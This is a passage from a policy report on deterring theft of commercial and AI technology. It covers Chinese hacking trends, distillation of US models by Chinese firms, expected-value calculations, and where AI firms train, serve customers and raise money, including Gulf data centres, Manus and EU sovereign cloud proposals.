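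The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. China's September 2015 agreement with the United States not to hack companies for commercial gain cannot explain all of this decline, because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking shortly before then, so the charges may have helped, even though none of the five has stood trial.

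Other explanations have nothing to do with American pressure. Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved military hackers into a new force, which probably disrupted their work for a while.

The hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would lower FireEye's count even if they broke in as often as before. If FireEye's chance of detecting a break-in fell to a third of what it had been, a 90 per cent fall in detected break-ins would still mean a 70 per cent fall in actual ones. Nobody knows how much the chance of detection changed.

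Some hacking continued. Within a month of the promise, CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies. In 2017 American prosecutors alleged that an employee of a Chinese contractor had taken files on a satellite-navigation product from the American company Trimble in January 2016, but they did not allege that Beijing was behind the theft. The Cloud Hopper break-ins, over which the United States charged two Chinese men in December 2018, began by about 2014 and continued throughout the measured decline. The hackers came in through a supplier, so they left few traces at each client.

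By late 2018 a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. China responded to the December charges by saying that its government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. The agreement probably reduced hacking for a year or two, or at least helped to keep it down, but the effect did not last. Lee-Makiyama, writing before the 2018 charges, described the agreement's effect as heavily disputed and pointed out that both sides had an incentive to cheat because cheating was hard to detect.

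### Why Europe did not get the same promise

China made similar promises to Britain in 2015 and to Australia and Canada in 2017. Lee-Makiyama argued that Beijing offered to negotiate with the core members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because they could hack back. He wrote that Beijing rebuffed Germany because neither Germany nor the EU had a credible deterrent. He proposed restricting China's access to the European market until Beijing changed its behaviour.

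The EU probably had little to threaten China with in 2015, since it created its cyber sanctions only in 2019. But threats are not the only possible explanation for which governments got bilateral promises from Beijing. Canada and Australia did not publicly threaten China with anything comparable to the American sanctions, and Beijing may have wanted goodwill from them on trade. EU countries also had a commitment from China through the G20, whose members include China, Germany, France, Italy and the EU itself. In November 2015 the G20 declared that no country should hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage. Europe lacked a penalty for breaking that commitment, and a bilateral promise would not have supplied one. Beijing's promise to Washington did not prevent the hacking that American prosecutors described in 2018.

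### Delays at Chinese AI companies

The most recent evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026 that American measures to prevent distillation and new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to delay Chinese models. Z.AI had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to the report as carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

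Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power. That loss is not certain, because the November rule requires licences above a certain amount of computing rather than banning access completely. cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a German-language version of the Reuters report, leaves out the condition and makes the slowdown sound certain.

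These claims come from unnamed people. They may know the companies' schedules well, but a model with roughly three trillion parameters could be late for ordinary engineering reasons, and a foreign competitor's safeguards are a convenient excuse. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so the delays attributed to it were forecasts. Z.AI had just released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the missing model may not have hurt the company much.

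The reported delays are evidence for deterrence by denial, not by punishment. Closing accounts and hiding a model's reasoning make copying less likely to succeed (lower p) and less useful (lower V). The chip rule also lowers V, because a copier needs computing power to train on the model's answers. The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so the delays do not show that any company has become afraid of being caught.

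Copiers can also switch to other developers' models when two developers make theirs harder to copy. A source cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) said Moonshot switched because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become harder to copy and the latest ones from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes. Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot has repeatedly denied the distillation accusations and attributes its progress to a redesigned software architecture.

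There is little sign that public accusations reduced the copying. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million in September, according to Constantin. Anthropic's total for all suspected distillation rose from 16 million to nearly 200 million, according to cash.ch. Better detection and a longer period could explain part of the increase. The figures also don't show whether the US Treasury secretary's threat of sanctions in July had any effect, because many of the exchanges may have taken place before it. As of early December, Washington had publicly named six companies but had not sanctioned any of them for distillation. The chance of punishment has so far been close to zero, even for companies that were identified.

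### Putting numbers into the inequality

A calculation with invented numbers shows why denial tends to matter more than prison. Suppose a state wants to steal technology that would cost it $200 million to develop, roughly what RAND reported for training Google's Gemini Ultra. The theft has an even chance of success and costs $2 million to organise. There is a one in ten chance that someone identifies and punishes the state, and the penalty would cost it $50 million. The state's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

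0.5 × 200 − 2 − 0.1 × 50 = 93

Suppose the thief, an employee, expects a sentence of about a year if convicted, like Ding's. If he wants $1 million for each year in prison and puts his chance of conviction at 30 per cent, the recruiter has to pay him another $300,000. A six-year sentence, about what prosecutors wanted for Ding, would raise that to $1.8 million. The table compares these sentences with other changes and repeats the calculation for technology worth only $15 million.

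| Change | State's gain if V is $15 million | State's gain if V is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | $93 million |
| One-year sentence | $0.2 million | $92.7 million |
| Six-year sentence | −$1.3 million | $91.2 million |
| Twice the chance of punishing the state | −$4.5 million | $88 million |
| Chance of success falls to 1 in 4 | −$3.3 million | $43 million |
| Chance of success falls to 1 in 10 | −$5.5 million | $13 million |

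If the technology is worth $200 million, even a six-year sentence reduces the state's gain by less than 2 per cent, while halving the chance of success reduces it by more than half. If the technology is worth $15 million, the theft is barely worth attempting, and a long sentence is enough to stop it. Prison would also matter more if it frightened engineers into refusing, because the recruiter might then find nobody suitable and the chance of success would fall. A prison sentence does not affect the state's calculation when the thief is a volunteer like Ding.

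The assumed chance of success may be too low. Thieves delivered the information in 77 per cent of the attempts that Kao and Tadepalli collected, but that share leaves out undiscovered attempts, successful or not. The penalty needed for deterrence depends even more on q, the assumed chance that it is imposed. Deterring the $200 million theft would take a penalty of $980 million if q is one in ten, but $245 million if q is four in ten.

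The table also overstates the effect of denial, because a state can try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the state tries up to ten times, stopping when it succeeds, it has about a 65 per cent chance of getting the technology. Its expected gain is about $85 million, almost as much as before the defences improved. This assumes that the victim learns nothing from the failed attempts and that the technology keeps its value, both of which are unlikely in AI. If both assumptions hold, though, a single attempt remains worthwhile until the chance of success falls below 3.5 per cent. If a stolen model is worth $2 billion because it erases a rival's lead, the threshold is 0.35 per cent.

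A state often has to decide whether a theft is worthwhile before it knows how useful the stolen files will be. Ding's documents, for example, might be worth $200 million to a state that could build a supercomputer from them, or very little if the defence's expert was right that nobody could.

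## Where AI firms build and run their systems

AI companies can also reduce the risk of theft through their choices of where to train models, run them for customers, employ researchers, incorporate, and raise money. A company may refuse a risk in one of these decisions and accept it in another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, but an Abu Dhabi investment fund co-led the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

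| Decision | What could leak | Who is best placed to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Unreleased weights and training code | The site's owner, its staff and the host government |
| Serving customers | Released weights and customers' data | The same people, and customers who copy answers |
| Research staff | Methods, plans and failed attempts | Employees, and a government that can put pressure on them |
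| Incorporation and funding | Whatever shareholders may see | Investors, and the governments behind them |

Export law affects all four because most developers depend on American-designed chips, and the US government can set conditions on the site, the owner or the customer.

### Training in the Gulf

Companies went to the Gulf mainly for power, land and money. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) cites a Deloitte report that points to cheap energy and available land, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds the region's abundant capital. The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, controls G42, so the landlord is hardly separate from the host government.

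This matters most for training, because a training cluster holds unreleased weights and the code that contains a developer's methods, and the host has physical access to both. No one is known to have publicly accused the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of taking a model this way, and Washington's terms have mostly been meant to keep China out.

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI firm. The Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. The article doubts that the understaffed American export-control office can enforce such terms. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that G42 had already begun removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments under American pressure. In 2025 the UAE agreed to cut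 AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the UAE that year, and Emirati funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

In November 2025 the US government let G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't list them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would prevent spying. G42 says its chips will run under a compliance framework that it designed and US authorities approved, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

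The American export-control office, BIS, went much further in July 2026. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there still need one, or have to convince BIS of their "compliance capabilities and track record". The rule sets no standard for guarding the buildings or networks. A year earlier, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* had listed unknowns about the deals, including who could use the data centres remotely and how Washington could punish violations. The rule does not resolve either issue. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in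 return.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. The two must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, a term BIS did not define. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) says the clause baffled export-control experts. It also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements.

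American ownership would make it easier to prosecute G42's managers for letting chips or data go to China. It would do less to limit physical access, since the buildings and most of the guards would stay in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's position may suit deterrence better, because Humain holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, which is a more precise threat than taking away a whole country's status.

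Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after American and Israeli air strikes in early 2026, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE will probably respond by spreading the campus over several sites and may put some of them underground. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

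Protecting against missiles calls for a different layout than protecting against spies. The draft standard for the highest level of security puts everything that handles the weights in a single building, while the Emirati plan would add sites, staff and network links that all need guarding. But a single campus shared by rival companies also carries a risk of espionage, as Just Security noted in 2025. Dispersal could reduce that risk if each American company ran its own site, but if G42 ran them all, it would mostly add places to break into.

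### Refusing customers because of their owners

A developer can serve customers in a country without storing model weights there, because the model can run elsewhere and send its answers over the network. Refusing those customers then restricts who may query the model. Anthropic has never sold Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic then barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Claude is not on sale.

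Anthropic gave security as the reason for the ban. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. The Chinese government says it has never asked companies to collect or hand over data abroad in violation of local law. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's willingness to lose that money makes its explanation more credible, although the ban also hurts its competitors.

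Anthropic's ban works on companies that use their own names. ByteDance's programming tool Trae, for example, dropped Claude two months after the ban. It works much less well on copiers who buy access from resellers under false identities, as the companies Anthropic accused in February 2026 allegedly did.

A 50 per cent ownership threshold also produces odd results. A company with 49 per cent Chinese ownership can remain a customer even if its Chinese shareholder effectively runs it. On a literal reading, Nexperia would lose access to Claude because Wingtech owns it, even though a Dutch court has taken away Wingtech's voting rights. A European subsidiary in this position cannot fix the problem, because it does not choose its owner.

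### Research laboratories in China

Several American companies have shrunk their research operations in China, but few have given security as the reason. IBM closed its main research and development units there in August 2024, affecting more than 1,000 people. The Wall Street Journal reported that an executive blamed a decline in IBM's infrastructure business in China and said the work would move to other countries. Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025. One of its scientists wrote on social media that the team was being dissolved because of strategic adjustments amid tensions between the United States and China. Amazon described job cuts in its cloud business as a difficult business decision.

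Microsoft's case has the clearest link to security. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated the future of its Beijing research laboratory, which opened in 1998 and trained many of China's leading AI specialists. Microsoft kept the laboratory, but researchers in China were not in the small teams that got early access to GPT-4. The company also said the laboratory did not work on quantum computing or facial recognition. Later that year, Microsoft offered several hundred cloud and AI staff in China transfers to countries such as the United States and Ireland, and described the offer as a normal part of running a global business.

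In July 2025 Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud systems, days after the news organisation ProPublica revealed the practice. Security was plainly the issue, though the concern was military data rather than AI technology, and nobody had shown that an engineer had stolen any data.

Running a research laboratory in China carries a risk of theft, because employees can remember training methods and take them elsewhere, and staff who live there are subject to Chinese laws on helping the intelligence services. But researchers keep their knowledge after a laboratory closes, and many will look for work at Chinese companies, which can then legally hire the whole team. Restricting what a laboratory works on, as Microsoft did, keeps the staff employed and limits what they can learn. This seems the better choice when most of the laboratory's work is published anyway.

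A company that is openly suspicious of China can also lose researchers elsewhere. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversary accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision.

### Manus and the limits of moving

Manus shows that a company may gain little by moving to another country. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in China in 2022, and in March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that browses the web and writes reports on its own. That summer it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. It previously had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

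Outsiders saw security rules as an obvious motive for Manus's move to Singapore, but the company did not give this reason. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* explains that from Singapore, Manus could take American venture capital and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. American law restricts investment in Chinese AI, and neither developer sells its models in China.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it had bought Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. While Beijing was reviewing the deal, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. China's foreign ministry said the government had followed its laws, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally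 resumes independent operations*. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* notes that the commission did not publish detailed reasons. The legal ground was security, because the commission acted through China's security review of foreign investment. The widespread view that Beijing feared losing AI talent and technology is an inference.

The companies took about four months to separate. Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus deleted some users' data from the period since the sale, after giving them time to copy it, and resumed independent operations on 1 September. The separation could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned about the product by then.

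Beijing had power over the deal because the founders and much of the technology came from China. It may also have had power over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers even though its social networks are blocked in China. A European government would have much less influence over an AI start-up that moved to California, because the EU's screening rules apply to incoming investment and do not stop a founder from leaving.

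According to Ekonomim, the Chinese internet company Tencent has been in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder, together with two of its early investors. If companies based in China ended up with more than half the shares, Anthropic's rule would cut Manus off from Claude. Chip export rules follow a similar principle. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). It also covers companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. Manus could then have its office in Singapore and still face most of the restrictions it left China to avoid.

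The November chip rule exempts American companies and their subsidiaries, which gives a cloud company in Malaysia a reason to find an American parent, whether or not this would better protect its data centre against theft.

### Taking money without giving access

In a 2025 memo to staff, published by Wired, Amodei explained why Anthropic treats Gulf investment and Gulf data centres differently. He argued that large training clusters in the region would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain, which they could use for military power or as leverage over democracies. He accepted that taking Gulf investment would also enrich such governments, but thought the company needed the capital to stay at the forefront.

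The distinction makes sense for theft. A shareholder without a board seat or technical reports learns little, while the host of a training cluster is physically close to the model weights. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is among Anthropic's known backers, but EnterpriseAM found that Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing did not give the size of any Gulf holding, because none reached the 5 per cent disclosure threshold. An investor can still gain influence without formal rights if the company expects to need more money later.

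European start-ups have a similar problem with American investors. US investors committed more than three times as much venture capital as European investors in 2023, according to the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and many European companies look abroad for money to grow. Some move their headquarters to be near those investors, which can transfer far more technology than a spy could take. Europe loses industry this way, but the moves are legal, so stricter rules against theft would not prevent them.

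### Clouds beyond the reach of foreign law

European demands for sovereign clouds mainly concern lawful access to data by an ally. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data they control, wherever it is stored. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that American authorities can also demand data held in European data centres. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, although he said this had not happened.

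The CLOUD Act is a limited threat to AI developers, because prosecutors need a criminal case to use it and the weights of a European model are seldom evidence of a crime. The EU has a similar law. Since August 2026, its e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one Member State order companies that offer services in the EU to produce data, wherever it is stored. Customers with sensitive data have more reason to worry than developers do. They can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a model normally has to process their text unencrypted to answer.

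Losing a service altogether could do more harm. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* quotes Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, apparently referring to this case when he asked whether a ministry or hospital might be next.

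The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to address a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Three American companies hold about 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, and European providers' share has fallen to 13 per cent. The proposal sorts cloud services for public bodies into four levels.

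| Level | Main requirement | Government data expected at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No non-EU state can switch the service off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Seat and control in the EU, staff with European nationality | 9% |
| 4 | Further conditions that extend to hardware | About 1% |

The first two levels allow foreign ownership, so about 90 per cent of government data could stay with companies that American courts can reach. That may be sensible for a town's parking records, but labelling an American company's service "sovereign" would not by itself protect the data from the CLOUD Act.

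Van Lanschot and Diego Solier, who are steering the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act through the European Parliament, presented a draft report on 11 November. They want accredited auditors and common standards to prevent "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A committee vote is due in March 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in April. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text, so none of this is binding yet.

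The French developer Mistral has made independence part of its business. It trained its first model in 2023 on computers from the American cloud company CoreWeave and on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. In June 2025 it announced its own computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips near Paris, which it offered to governments and companies as an alternative to American and Chinese providers. In February 2026 it announced a €1.2 billion project in Sweden, where electricity is relatively cheap and mostly low-carbon. Mistral's public argument for independence is about who controls the technology and the data, and has had little to do with theft.

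Mistral also depends on foreign companies. Its chips are American, and it planned a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also backs Anthropic. The French state can send police and inspectors to that site, which is an advantage over a site in Abu Dhabi. Whether MGX could learn anything secret depends on the terms of its investment.

### How much security weighs

No published survey appears to cover how AI developers weigh theft against power, cost, capital and chips when choosing where to build. The available figures are about customers. According to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, the research company Gartner found that a fifth of European computing workloads were moving to local clouds because of concerns about foreign access. That figure does not show where companies train their models.

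A rough calculation shows how electricity prices can outweigh the risk of theft when a firm chooses a site. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If electricity costs five cents less per kilowatt-hour at one site than at another, the cheaper site saves $438 million a year. If that site also raises the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points, the expected loss on a model worth $200 million to its owner rises by $10 million a year, far less than the savings. The added risk would cancel the savings only if a theft cost the company about $8.8 billion.

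Some leading developers may be above that figure. Anthropic's investors expected a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion in October 2026, and if the theft of a model reduced that value by 1 per cent, the company would lose $15 billion. But a company counts only its own losses, and a government that fears a foreign army using the model would put the loss higher. The five percentage points are a guess, and nobody has published an estimate of how much a site's location changes the risk.

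The cost of chips can matter more than the cost of electricity. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus will cost about $30 billion, or $500 million a month if written off over five years. If the equipment stands idle for a month while the owner waits for a grid connection, the loss exceeds a year's saving on cheap power. Guarding the building costs far less, with fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, according to security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM.

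A developer also wants assurance that it can replace its chips. European countries cannot promise this because the US government controls chip exports. The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 would have treated most Member States less favourably than countries such as France and Germany. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states were among those that would have faced stricter licensing (Calcara and Meyers, 2026, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*). The Trump administration scrapped the rule before companies had to comply, but its own policy has changed several times since. Anyone choosing between Warsaw and Paris for a ten-year investment has to consider that the distinction between Member States could return.

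### What Member States can offer

Strict rules attract some companies and repel others. A hospital or defence ministry may buy AI only from a provider that foreign governments cannot command, which brings business to companies such as Mistral but closes part of the market to American cloud companies. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, calls the rules on ownership and staff nationality discriminatory.

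A study by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, estimates that the proposal would cost €115 billion over ten years, about six times the Commission's upper estimate. CCIA Europe paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the total would come from effects on private companies. The proposal lets the Commission extend the strictest requirements to sectors such as banking and energy, but the Commission has not decided to do so. Without the €80 billion, the estimate is about €35 billion, or twice the Commission's upper estimate. The study is much more useful as a warning against extending the rules carelessly than as a forecast.

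The proposal does not restrict who may build data centres, so the European Pirate Party warned that faster permits could strengthen the large American companies, according to Digital Magazin. Reserving new sites for European operators would leave Europe with fewer sites. An EU call launched in July 2026 aims to mobilise €20 billion in public and private money for very large AI data centres, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). That is less than the cost of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Europe also depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, so the hardware conditions at level 4 will be hard for AI systems to meet.

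European ownership does not protect a data centre from hackers. A small European provider may be safe from an American warrant and still have weaker defences than Amazon, and a state that wants a model's weights will attack whichever site is easiest. Member States should therefore treat theft and foreign control as separate risks. Protection against theft ought to be the same for every data centre that holds a leading model's weights, whoever owns it. Ownership rules make sense only for data that a foreign court order or a sudden cut-off could seriously compromise. Foreign investors can plan for a demanding security standard if it is clear and lasts, but they are more likely to stay away if they cannot tell which rules will apply in five years.

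Governments could also limit their own access to data centres. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in a Luxembourg data centre since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. A Member State could offer a foreign AI developer a weaker guarantee, such as requiring a judge's order for entry and a record of every visit. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would also keep out police investigating a theft and European regulators checking whether the developer protects its weights.
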